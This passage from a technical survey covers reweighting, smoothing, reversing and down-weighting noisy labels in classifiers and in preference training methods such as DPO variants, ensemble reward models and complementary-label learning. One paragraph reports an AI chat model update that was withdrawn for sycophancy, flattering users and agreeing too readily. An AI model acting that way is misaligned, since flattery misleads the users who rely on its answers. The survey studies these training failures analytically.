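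The extra weight makes up for the missing negatives. If only 20% of outputs of a certain kind are good (r = 0.2), then for each good one in the data there are four bad ones that the pipeline never stored. A good example of that kind therefore moves the classifier towards "bad". This resembles reversing the label, but the method treats every label as correct and uses r to account for the outputs left out of the dataset. Using these weights on data that also contains the rejected outputs would count the bad ones twice.

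When the data contain both kinds of output, the right weights are r for "good" and 1 − r for "bad". When the data contain only positives, these simpler weights generally lead to the wrong classifier, even with unlimited data. Ishida and colleagues trained networks to tell T-shirts from sneakers using only pictures of T-shirts, and the simple weights gave 58% accuracy while the (1 − r)/r weights gave 90%. But the simple weights did better at telling airplanes from trucks, with 87% against 82%.

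The method is highly sensitive to small values of r. An example with r = 0.01 gets a weight of 99 as a negative, so Ishida and colleagues raised all lower values to 0.01. Random errors in r did limited damage in three of their tests on artificial data, where noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 lowered accuracy by about four points compared with almost no noise.

Systematic errors do more harm. In *Binary Classification from Positive Data with Skewed Confidence*, Shinoda, Kaji and Sugiyama (2020) distorted r by raising it to a power. A power of 0.3 turns a confidence of 50% into 81%, which resembles the overconfidence of AI judges. When the two classes overlapped heavily, this distortion cut accuracy to 60.7%, compared with 75.9% for a classifier trained on correct labels of both kinds. A power of 4, which makes r underconfident, cut accuracy to 63.6%. When the classes barely overlapped,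 the losses were under two percentage points.

Shinoda and colleagues repaired the skew with one number from outside the data, the share of positives that a good classifier would misclassify. They tried different powers of r until the trained classifier's error rate on positives matched that number, and accuracy returned to 75.8%. Even when the number was 50% too low or too high, accuracy stayed at 73% or above.

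### Smoothing a label, and doing the opposite

Label smoothing softens a label by moving part of its weight to the alternatives. With two answers and a smoothing rate s, the given answer gets 1 − s/2 and the other gets s/2, so s = 0.2 turns a label of (1, 0) into (0.9, 0.1). This discourages the model from making overconfident predictions.

*To Smooth or Not?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also tests negative smoothing rates. At s = −0.4, the given answer gets a weight of 1.2 and the other gets −0.2, so training rewards the model for making the opposite answer less likely. The paper proves that, with equal flip rates, the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues is a form of negative smoothing. At a flip rate of ε = 0.2, the matching smoothing rate is −0.67, which again gives weights of 1.33 and −0.33.

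Noisy labels are already soft on average. If a model sees many similar examples and 30% of their labels are flipped, it learns to give the true label a probability of 70% without any smoothing. Positive smoothing moves that probability closer to 50%, while negative smoothing moves it back towards 100%. Wei and colleagues derive that if s* is the best smoothing rate for clean labels, the best rate at flip rate ε is (s* − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is negative once ε exceeds s*/2. With s* = 0.2, the best rate is negative when more than 10% of labels are flipped.

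The experiments support the general prediction that noisier labels favor negative smoothing, but they give less support to the exact switching point. On Splice, a benchmark about DNA sequences, a smoothing rate of 0.8 gave 98.0% accuracy with clean labels and a rate of −8 gave 94.3%. With 40% of the labels flipped, the 0.8 rate gave 76.0%, the −8 rate gave 84.5%, and no smoothing gave 80.6%. If s* is 0.8, the formula predicts that positive smoothing should stay ahead until 40% of the labels are flipped, but negative rates were already best at 10%. The clean results may have been too close to identify s*, since all rates from 0 to 0.8 gave between 97.6% and 98.0%.

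Negative smoothing had limited benefits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best negative rate beat the best positive one by about three points with 60% noise and by almost nothing with 20%. Some of these models settled on poor solutions unless they first had a period of ordinary training. With 60% noise, negative smoothing reached 78% accuracy, while a method called ELR reached 89%.

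The choice between softening and sharpening a label also depends on the source of the doubt. If 40% of competent readers prefer response B, the model should learn 60% for A. If nearly everyone would prefer A on a careful reading but the overseer misreads 40% of such pairs, the trainer should try to correct those errors.

### Three ways to adjust DPO

Three variants of DPO apply these ideas to preference pairs. A DPO update raises the probability of the response labelled "better" and lowers that of the other. A weight sets the update's size and direction. Here p is the probability that the policy currently assigns to the label being right. Ordinary DPO gives the update a weight of 1 − p, so it changes the policy most where the policy disagrees with the label.

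- **cDPO** (conservative DPO) is label smoothing for preference pairs. It trains the policy towards a probability of 1 − ε for the label, and its weight is 1 − p − ε.
- **rDPO** (robust DPO), from Chowdhury and colleagues, uses the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues. Its weight is 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε).
- **FA-DPO** (flipping-aware DPO), from Xu and colleagues, fits the policy to the observed labels through the formula (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). It multiplies the DPO weight by (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε].

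For a policy that gives the label a probability of 0.6, the weights are:

| Flip rate ε | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.733 | 0.257 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | undefined | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.933 | −0.327 |

At ε = 0.2, cDPO and FA-DPO weaken the update, while rDPO strengthens it. The larger rDPO step goes in the right direction four times out of five, which on average makes up for the flipped pairs. But at flip rates under one half, the rDPO weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), so training keeps updating on pairs the policy has already learned, including those with flipped labels. At ε = 0.5, cDPO has a small negative weight because it pulls the policy's preference from 0.6 back toward 0.5, whereas FA-DPO gives the pair zero weight.

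The formulas for cDPO, rDPO and FA-DPO all reverse a label when the flip rate ε is above one half. At ε = 0.8, the weights of cDPO and rDPO are both negative, and each method's update is the same as for the reversed label at ε = 0.2. Xu and colleagues describe reversal as a capability that cDPO and rDPO lack. This is true of the methods as published, because both use one flip rate for the whole dataset and Chowdhury and colleagues require it to be below one half. FA-DPO adds a separate estimate of ε for each pair, and a trainer could put the same estimates into the other two formulas.

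### How the three methods performed

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on flips that matched its assumptions. They reversed 40% of the labels in 10,000 preference pairs at random, then trained GPT-2 Large on the pairs to write positive film reviews. A separate sentiment model scored the reviews. After 1,000 training steps, the average score was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO with clean labels also scored 0.99. On real preference data with an unknown flip rate, they tried four values of ε and got the best results with 0.1. With that value, rDPO improved the win rate of a Llama 2 model by 51% relative to its starting point, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO.

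In a simulation, Xu and colleagues reversed labels according to visible features of each pair, such as response length. A randomly initialised model computed a flip probability from these features, and they reversed every label whose probability was above 0.8. They then trained a small model, Pythia-1B, on the public preference dataset UltraFeedback and measured how often it ranked clean test pairs correctly. With 40% of labels reversed, FA-DPO ranked 70.8% of the pairs correctly, compared with 53.9% for cDPO, 51.9% for DPO and 47.7% for rDPO. With Llama 3.1 8B, FA-DPO reached 78.9% and the best alternative reached 66.6%.

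Flips that follow a pattern hurt methods that assume a uniform rate, but they are easier to undo than random ones. Under Chowdhury and colleagues' rule, 10,000 labels with 40% random flips are as useful as about 400 clean ones. If the flipped labels form a group that the trainer can identify, reversing that group recovers all 10,000. The simulation was close to this favourable case because a pair's features completely determined whether its label was reversed, which may not be true of human errors. FA-DPO estimated the flips from length alone, which made its task harder, but length was one of the features that caused them.

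The gains were also smaller in the models' written responses. With 40% of labels flipped, an AI judge preferred Pythia's responses to those of its starting model 69.8% of the time after FA-DPO and 64.4% after DPO. The difference was larger for Llama (68.5% against 56.1%).

FA-DPO estimates flip rates without an audit. It predicts ε from response length, the probabilities the policy assigns to the two responses, and the policy's preference between them, and it alternates between updating this predictor and updating the policy. Its loss has the ambiguity described at the start of this section, because replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε leaves the loss unchanged. The labels therefore can't determine which solution is right, and the choice depends on the policy's early preferences. The proof that the flip estimates converge assumes that the policy's preferences are already accurate.

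Xu and colleagues train the flip predictor in a warm-up phase before the two take turns. On a second dataset with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

The estimates made little difference when no extra labels were flipped. On UltraFeedback as published, FA-DPO ranked 73.1% of test pairs correctly, 2.3 points more than the best alternative. Its win rate was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for ordinary DPO.

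## Reversing preference labels in reward modelling

Most experiments with cDPO, rDPO and FA-DPO used labels that researchers had reversed on purpose. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) instead looked for wrong labels in real human data and reversed them. Their main dataset was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, about 170,000 pairs of responses that crowd workers had compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. These labels are noisy, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers only about 63% of the time.

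### Ten reward models vote on each label

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same response pairs, shuffled differently each time. For each pair, they subtracted the score of the response labelled worse from that of the response labelled better, then averaged the difference over the ten models. They call this average the preference strength. A negative value means that the response labelled worse got the higher average score. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative value, even though the models had trained on those labels.

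In one pair with a strength of −5.86, a user asks how to study for a test efficiently, and the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. In a pair with a strength of 0.0027, a user asks for a running routine, and both responses ask what kind the user wants. In a pair with a strength of 9.16, the annotator preferred a refusal to give out a singer's home address over a response that supplied one.

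The annotators only compared the responses, so the measure of doubt comes entirely from the ensemble. A strength near zero means the ensemble barely favours either response, while a strength of −5.86 means it strongly favours the one labelled as worse.

As a check, the team sorted held-out pairs by preference strength into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 16.4% of pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 95.6% in the highest. The margin of error is about 3 points for the lowest group and 4 for the middle one, so agreement is far below chance in the lowest group and barely distinguishable from an even split in the middle one.

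The 16.4% applies only to about the bottom 3% of the held-out pairs. The 25% of training pairs with negative strength include many just below zero, where the annotator was probably right about half the time. Reversing every negative pair would therefore correct some bad labels but leave many others about as likely to be wrong as before.

### Training on one tenth at a time

Wang and colleagues next split the training data into ten equal parts by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each part. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on held-out pairs. Models trained on the next two tenths, where the preference strength was close to zero, were right about half the time. The other six tenths produced useful models, although the model trained on the highest tenth was not the best because it overfitted. When the team reversed the labels in the two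 lowest tenths and retrained, the models were about as good as those trained on normal data.

Reversing labels thus worked on pairs where the ensemble confidently disagreed with the annotator. A reward model learned almost nothing from pairs on which the ensemble was undecided, and reversing their labels would not have changed that.

The worse-than-chance result is weaker evidence of wrong labels than it looks. The ten models learned whatever pattern most labels follow, and the lowest tenths hold the labels that go against it. A model trained only on those labels would learn something like the opposite pattern and score below 50% on held-out labels that mostly follow the usual one. This would happen even if the unusual labels were sincere. GPT-4's disagreement with the annotators is better evidence because GPT-4 was not part of the ensemble, though it may share some of the ensemble's preferences.

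### Effects on the trained policy

The team's conference paper, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), tested policies trained with the resulting reward models. One reward model learned from data in which the team had reversed the labels with the lowest strength. Another learned from soft labels, which turn the preference strength s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), that the annotator's choice is right. GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's responses with those from ordinary training, on 100 prompts per test:

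| Test | Reversal: win / tie / loss | Soft labels: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 66 / 24 / 10 | 69 / 24 / 7 |
| Helpfulness | 20 / 60 / 20 | 24 / 60 / 16 |
| Summaries, familiar kind of text | 53 / 5 / 42 | 64 / 8 / 28 |
| Summaries, unfamiliar kind of text | 53 / 12 / 35 | 61 / 5 / 34 |

Reversal clearly helped with harmful requests and made no difference to helpfulness. Its lead of 53 to 42 on familiar summaries could easily be chance. Soft labels had a larger lead than reversal in all four tests, though the differences were mostly small for 100 prompts. Soft labels also need no cut-off. The formula gives the chosen response a probability of 0.3% in the study-advice pair, 50% in the running pair and 99.99% in the home-address pair, so it reverses the first label, neutralises the second and keeps the third.

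On the original held-out labels, ordinary training reached a higher peak accuracy than the methods that corrected labels. It lost that lead when GPT-4 relabelled the held-out data. The paper attributes the higher peak to fitting noise, which is plausible, but the conclusion depends on accepting GPT-4's labels as correct.

### RLTHF and its edited ground truth

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a similar margin to save human labour. An AI model labels all the pairs, a reward model trains on those labels, and the procedure ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. Labels below a cut-off, which the reward model contradicts most strongly, are reversed without human review. People label the pairs just above the cut-off, where the reward model is less certain, and a new round begins.

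With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, accuracy rose to 89.6%, from 74.7% for GPT-4o's own labels. The improvement depended on the human labels. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% after five rounds with human input, but only to 75.7% after five rounds without it.

These accuracies have a problem, however, because some of the "human" labels in the experiments were not the ones people gave. Before starting, the team trained a reward model on the original annotations and reversed every label that contradicted its predictions, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. They then used the edited labels as the ground truth throughout. These labels match that reward model's predictions whether or not they are right. The reward models under test used the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the edited labels were probably easier for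 them to predict. For comparison, Wang and colleagues' reward models reached only about 70% on the original HH-RLHF labels.

A separate test in *RLTHF* gives more independent support for the reversals. *RLTHF* trained one policy with DPO on the original labels and another on the edited ones, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each with the starting model. On HH-RLHF, the win rate was 51.0% with the original labels and 55.7% with the edited ones. On TL;DR, the rates were 59.4% and 60.2%. With about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, the HH-RLHF difference is too large to be sampling error, but the TL;DR difference isn't.

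### RE-PO fades most labels it doubts

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability w that each label is right. The estimate combines p, the probability that the policy currently gives to the label, with η, the annotator's estimated reliability:

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].

Training uses the label with weight w and its opposite with weight 1 − w. The method then updates each annotator's η to the average w of their labels. If η = 0.9 and p = 0.02, then w = 0.155, so the opposite label gets a weight of 0.845.

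The formula flips the direction of training only for annotators who are wrong more often than right, although Cao and colleagues write that a low w flips it. Training on the mixed label moves the policy's probability towards w, which is higher than p whenever η is above one half. In the example, the probability moves from 0.02 towards 0.155, so the update still favours the annotator's choice but is about 14% as strong as in ordinary DPO. The update is the same as FA-DPO's with a flip rate of 1 − η. If η is below one half, the method reverses all of the annotator's labels, including those that match the policy's preferences.

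RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate of DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge, from 28.5% to 35.5% for a Mistral model and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama 3. The training data for these runs didn't identify annotators, so the method treated all labels as coming from one annotator with a starting reliability of 0.9. The gains therefore almost certainly came from giving doubtful labels less weight rather than reversing them. Cao and colleagues also warn that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

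### How many reversed labels a method can find

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) calculates how much a single label can reveal about whether it was reversed. Suppose that people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and that a label is as likely to be reversed as not. Even someone who knew the 73% figure would be wrong 27% of the time about whether the label was reversed. For a pair that divides people evenly, the error rate is 50%. Finding every reversed label among 20,000 pairs would require people to be almost unanimous about every pair.

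The RW-DPO method starts every label at a weight of 1. A label keeps that weight if the policy agrees with it or disagrees only mildly. The weight falls if the policy disagrees more strongly. A label with a weight of one half has no effect, and at a weight of zero, training uses the opposite label. In simulations where only clear-cut pairs had reversed labels, the method flagged 95% of the reversed labels and 0.8% of the correct ones.

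The method was much less precise with a real language model. Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in 19,852 pairs and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Of the method's total correction, 26%, 43% and 51% respectively fell on truly reversed pairs. It flagged 30 to 31% of the reversed labels and 11 to 13% of the correct ones. At a 20% flip rate, it flagged about 60 reversed labels and 96 correct ones out of every 1,000 labels. Reversing everything it flagged would have cut label accuracy from 80% to about 76%. In this experiment, the method was set only to weaken the flagged labels, which was safer because at most half of the flags were right at any flip rate.

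The trained policies still performed well. Against a policy trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels, RW-DPO won 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons as the share of reversed labels rose, while ordinary DPO on the same noisy labels fell from 45.9% to 34.5%. But another method, PLC-DPO, did equally well even though it corrected reversed labels no more often than chance would predict. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were reversed, so a high win rate is poor evidence that a method has identified the reversed labels.

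### Weighting by confidence without reversing

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) train a small language model on a minority of the human labels and use it to label the remaining pairs. If the small model labels one response as better with probability c, the pair gets a weight of 2c − 1 in the training of a larger model. The weight is 0.04 at c = 0.52, 0.5 at c = 0.75 and 0.9 at c = 0.95. If the small model is calibrated, its flip rate ε is 1 − c, so the weight equals the 1 − 2ε that worked best in the example of 1,000 labels. Because the small model always picks the response with the higher probability, the weight can't be negative and no label is ever reversed.

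Training on only the most confident 30% of the small model's labels worked better than training on all of them or on human labels. With weighting, 20% of the human annotations beat ordinary DPO with all of them. These results come from single runs graded by a reward model. The reward model's scores may agree more with a small model's labels than with human labels, which would exaggerate the advantage. The weighting also gives no protection if the small model is confidently wrong about some type of pair, since those labels get the most weight.

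### Tolerance of reversed labels

Finding the reversed labels matters less if training can tolerate them. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed labels at random in four preference datasets and trained reward models from four base models. They report that performance held up until 30 to 40% of labels were reversed. At 30%, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, depending on the dataset and the base model. The low end is a serious loss, since a reward model with 70% peak accuracy would fall to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

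Randomly reversing preference labels pulls a reward model's probabilities towards 50% without changing which response it prefers. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, so it can stay the same while the model's confidence falls sharply. Shen and colleagues observed this shift in all their models and datasets.

Their result doesn't cover reversals that follow a pattern. If a reward model wrongly reverses every label that favours a shorter answer, no correct labels of that kind remain to offset the mistakes. Policies can also perform worse even when reward-model accuracy barely changes. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, 30% random reversals cut the win rate of ordinary DPO by about 15 points compared with clean labels.

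### Who chose the reversals and who graded the result

If the model that picks labels to reverse also grades the outcome, the corrections will look good whether or not they are. The studies mostly avoided this:

| Method | What judged the labels | What graded the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble voting | Ten reward models based on Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo |
| RLTHF's edited labels | A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B | The edited labels, for accuracy; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for responses |
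| RE-PO | The policy in training | AI judges, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in a repeat test |
| RW-DPO | The policy in training | A Skywork reward model, plus the known list of reversed labels |
| Confidence weighting | A small language model | Separately trained reward models |

Only RLTHF's accuracy figures are clearly circular. Elsewhere the grader was a different model, but different models can make the same mistakes. The three language models, for example, repeated 87% to 96% of another judge's confident errors. Wang and colleagues checked their grader, GPT-4, against people, who agreed with it on 91% of comparisons and with one another on 93%. The list of reversed labels in Luo and colleagues' experiment is the strongest check in the table because it doesn't depend on any model's judgment. It also showed that few of the flags were right.

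### Minority preferences

A label that contradicts the ensemble may record an uncommon preference rather than a mistake. Suppose that 75 of 100 annotators sincerely prefer a blunt answer and 25 prefer a gentle one. A well-trained ensemble gives the blunt answer a 75% chance of winning, so all 25 labels for the gentle answer have a preference strength of about −1.1. Reversing them leaves 100 labels for the blunt answer, and dropping them leaves 75. Either way, no labels for the gentle answer remain, and the next reward model learns that everybody prefers the blunt one. Soft labels avoid this because replacing all 100 labels with the ensemble's 75% preserves the split.

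The ensemble's scores would be the same if everyone preferred the blunt answer and a quarter of the annotators had misread the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose tests that can help tell these cases apart. An annotator with a real preference should give the same answer a week later, or when the question is reworded or the responses are reordered. An annotator with no opinion will often change their answer.

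Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotations into four kinds and suggest a treatment for each. If the annotator has no real preference, the trainer should exclude the answer or give it less weight. If the annotator made up a preference on the spot, the trainer should use the answer cautiously and improve the question. If the questionnaire produced the answer, the trainer should fix the questionnaire or screen the annotators. The trainer should train on genuine preferences, using methods that can represent disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues don't recommend reversing the label for any of the four kinds.

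The choice of annotators can change the result substantially. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Their filter removes people who contradict themselves, so a consistent minority can pass it. RE-PO's reliability score instead measures agreement with the policy. On a dataset with 227 annotators, most scored high and a smaller group scored much lower. Cao and colleagues describe the smaller group as noisy, but someone who consistently reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" could also score low. If that person's score fell below one half, RE-PO would train the policy on the opposite of everything they chose.

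### Thumbs-up, thumbs-down and no rating

Chat products often collect ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. A thumbs-down is a negative label, but a missing thumbs-up usually means only that the user didn't click. Suppose that 90% of responses are good, and that users give a thumbs-up to 2% of the good ones and 0.5% of the bad ones. Although a good response is then four times as likely to get a thumbs-up, 89.9% of the responses without one are also good, so a pipeline that labelled them all as bad would be wrong about 90% of the time.

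Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains directly on single responses marked desirable or undesirable. For each response, it computes r, the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability before training. The reference point z is an estimate of how far the policy has moved overall. Training increases σ(β(r − z)) for desirable responses and σ(β(z − r)) for undesirable ones, where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and β sets its steepness. Training on an undesirable response therefore pushes its probability down relative to the reference point, without indicating which response should replace it.

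The S-curve is steepest in the middle and flat at both ends. If a user gives a thumbs-down to a response that training has already made much more likely, so that β(z − r) is −4, the push is only 7% of its maximum. So KTO largely ignores the labels that the policy contradicts most strongly, which are the ones an ensemble method would reverse. This protects the policy from careless clicks but makes it slow to unlearn bad habits.

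Sincere user ratings can also mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

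Reversing doubtful ratings would not have solved this, because a thumbs-up for flattery can accurately record what the user liked. Before release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well. That trial was partly circular, because OpenAI's measures of success in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

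## Marking an answer as wrong when there are many answers

A thumbs-down marks a response as bad without naming a better one. Researchers in classification, which assigns each example to one of a fixed set of classes, have studied such negative labels since 2017 and call them complementary labels. A complementary label names a class the example does not belong to, such as "not a bird" for a photograph of a dog. An example can have one or several complementary labels (*Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, 2026).

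Complementary labels are easier to collect than ordinary ones. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2019) suggests picking a class at random and asking a worker whether the example belongs to it. A "yes" gives an ordinary label and a "no" gives a complementary one. The worker doesn't have to search through all the classes.

### Safer and weaker

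A label's information in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which it narrows the possibilities. With ten equally likely classes, naming the right one gives log₂(10) = 3.32 bits. Ruling one out leaves nine and gives log₂(10/9) = 0.15 bits, about 22 times less. But nine different exclusions for the same example leave only one class, so together they give the full 3.32 bits. *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (2026) studies questions about a whole set of classes, where a "no" acts like several complementary labels. If the set holds five of the ten classes, a "no" gives 1 bit.

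In return, complementary labels are rarely wrong. A complementary label is wrong only when it names the true class. *CAVA* (2026) calls this error diagonal noise, and it pushes the model away from the right answer. Suppose that 40% of the ordinary labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, and that a trainer replaces each one with a complementary label drawn at random from the other nine classes. A correct ordinary label always produces a correct complementary label, because the labelled class can't be drawn. If the ordinary label is wrong, the true class is among the nine and is drawn one time in nine. About 0.4/9 = 4.4% of the complementary labels are therefore wrong.

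| Number of classes | Bits from naming the right class | Bits from ruling one out | Wrong exclusions if 40% of labels are wrong | Wrong exclusions if drawn blindly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 50% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 4.4% | 10% |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.4% | 1% |

With two classes, ruling one out still amounts to choosing the other, so the error rate stays at 40% and the advantage disappears.

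The last column matters because 4.4% looks better than it is. With ten equally common classes, someone who excluded classes without looking at the examples would be wrong only 10% of the time, so a set of exclusions that is right 88% of the time is worse than chance.

### Negative learning from noisy labels

*NLNL* (Kim, Yim and colleagues, 2019) uses random exclusions to train image classifiers on noisy labels. If a photograph of a dog is labeled "car", ordinary training teaches the network "car" every time. The paper's method, negative learning, randomly picks a class other than "car" on each pass and teaches the network, for example, "not a bird". The loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the network's probability for the chosen class. Language-model researchers call this the unlikelihood loss.

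The full procedure starts with negative learning on all the images. It then continues negative learning only on images whose given label has a probability above 1/K for K classes, or 10% with ten classes. Next, it switches to ordinary training on images whose given label has a probability above 50%, and treats the rest as mislabelled. A fresh network learns from the images that passed and predicts label probabilities for the others. A final network trains on both groups.

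On CIFAR-10 with 27% of the labels wrong, the procedure flagged 27.6% of the images as mislabelled. It caught 96% of the wrong labels, and 94% of its flags were right. In another test, with 40% of the labels wrong, the final network reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for ordinary training and 87.6% for the best rival method.

Much of this success came from the filtering. With 45% of the labels wrong, Kim and colleagues tested going straight from negative learning to sorting the images. The network's confidence in the given label exceeded 50% for only 11% of the images, so the procedure flagged the other 89%, and final accuracy was 72.5% instead of 91.2%. Leaving out only the middle stage lowered accuracy almost as much, to 72.9%. In that stage the network stops training on labels to which it assigns low probability, so the best results depended on dropping labels as well as on teaching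 the network which classes an image does not belong to.

Negative learning also has the same target as ordinary training. For a large group of similar dog photographs with 40% wrong labels, spread evenly over the other classes, both losses are lowest when the network gives "dog" a probability of 60%. For a single dog photograph labelled "car", repeatedly drawing classes to mark as wrong eventually rules out every class except "car", so enough training would still teach the wrong label, but more slowly. If the network gives "dog" 90%, ordinary training pushes that probability down on every pass, while negative learning pushes it down equally hard on only one pass in nine.

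The procedure failed to converge when 80% of the labels were wrong, probably because its exclusions were then wrong 8.9% of the time, hardly better than the 10% expected from excluding a class at random. Kim and colleagues dismiss this case as unrealistic, but ordinary training still reached 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that noise level.

More classes also slow learning. With K classes, one exclusion at the start of training raises the score of the true class in proportion to 1/(K(K − 1)), which is 1/90 for ten classes and 1/9,900 for a hundred. Kim and colleagues made up for this factor of 110 by drawing 110 exclusions per image on each pass, which works only if an ordinary label is available to draw them from. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (Mai, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that learning from complementary labels alone has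 remained competitive mainly with ten classes. Its method restricts the exclusions to a subset of the classes, since spreading them over all classes dilutes the signal. This raised accuracy more than sevenfold over traditional methods on image sets with 100 and 200 classes.

### A loss that can fall without limit

When an overseer has given just one exclusion per example, the trainer can't draw new ones. Ishida and colleagues derive a loss for this situation that equals, on average, the ordinary loss on the true class. If the label rules out class k, the loss is

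(sum of the losses on all K classes) − (K − 1) × (loss on class k).

The derivation assumes that the label is equally likely to name any of the wrong classes. If a photograph shows a dog and there are ten classes, the label could name any of the other nine. Averaged over those nine possible labels, the subtracted term equals the total loss on the wrong classes, which leaves the loss on "dog". With two classes, the formula leaves the loss on the class that the label did not name, which is the same as reversing the label.

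Like the correction for two-way flips, this formula subtracts a loss, and here the subtraction does serious harm. Suppose the network gives "dog" 90% and splits the other 10% evenly among the nine wrong classes. With the logarithmic loss, the exclusion "not a bird" then has a loss of 0.105, the same as the ordinary loss on "dog". If the network lowers "bird" to 0.01% and moves the difference to the other wrong classes, the loss drops to −38.5, although "dog" is still at 90%. The loss has no lower bound, because the formula subtracts the logarithmic loss on "bird", which grows without limit as the probability of "bird" approaches zero.

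If the data contained all nine exclusions for this photograph, the average would still be 0.105. With only one exclusion, a flexible network can memorise which class each label rules out, and the training loss stops measuring how well the network classifies. Ishida and colleagues saw this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The training loss of a simple linear model fell below zero after about 100 passes through the data, and its test accuracy peaked at about the same time. A neural network's loss fell below zero much sooner, and its test accuracy then dropped sharply.

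Their remedy splits the loss into one part for each true class. Each part estimates an ordinary loss, which can't be negative, so a negative estimate is a sign of overfitting. The non-negative correction replaces negative parts with zero, so pushing them lower no longer reduces the total loss. A stronger version, gradient ascent, reverses the direction of training on those parts to undo some of the overfitting. Both versions lose the original formula's guarantee of being right on average. The original formula is still useful for comparing finished models on held-out complementary labels, which the models can't have memorised.

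In *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead*, Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020) traced the overfitting to the gradient, the direction in which each example pushes the network. The formula's gradient is right on average but very noisy when each example has one fixed exclusion. On CIFAR-10, the gradient's mean squared error was about 250 times that of the negative-learning loss. When they drew a new exclusion for every example on each pass, the training loss fluctuated but did not stay negative.

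They recommend losses that simply lower the probability of the excluded class, including −log(1 − p). Such losses give a slightly biased gradient, but −log(1 − p) can't fall below zero, and its push fades as p approaches zero. Chou and colleagues compared the options with one exclusion per image:

| Loss | Accuracy on MNIST, small network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased formula | 80.1% | 29.1% |
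| Non-negative correction | 86.7% | 33.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 90.9% | 41.1% |
| −log(1 − p) | 94.7% | 53.9% |

Even the best of these falls far short of training with ordinary labels. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a different network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even with a fifth of its labels wrong. Non-negative corrections remain in use, and *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) lists them among the representative methods.

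### Low probabilities as negative labels

A classifier can also supply negative labels from its own predictions. In semi-supervised learning, people label a small part of the data, and a classifier trained on that part labels the rest. Researchers call the classifier's labels pseudo-labels and usually discard those with low confidence.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph 50% for "cat", 42% for "dog" and 1% for each of eight other classes, including "truck". It has low confidence in choosing between cat and dog, but high confidence that each of the other eight is wrong. Training on "not a truck" therefore agrees with the classifier's judgment instead of reversing it. If all eight exclusions are right, they give 2.32 bits of information, more than two thirds of what a full label would give, but they don't determine whether the photograph shows a cat or a dog.

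Rizve, Duarte and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling*, built a method called UPS that works this way. It applies two tests to every class of every unlabelled image:

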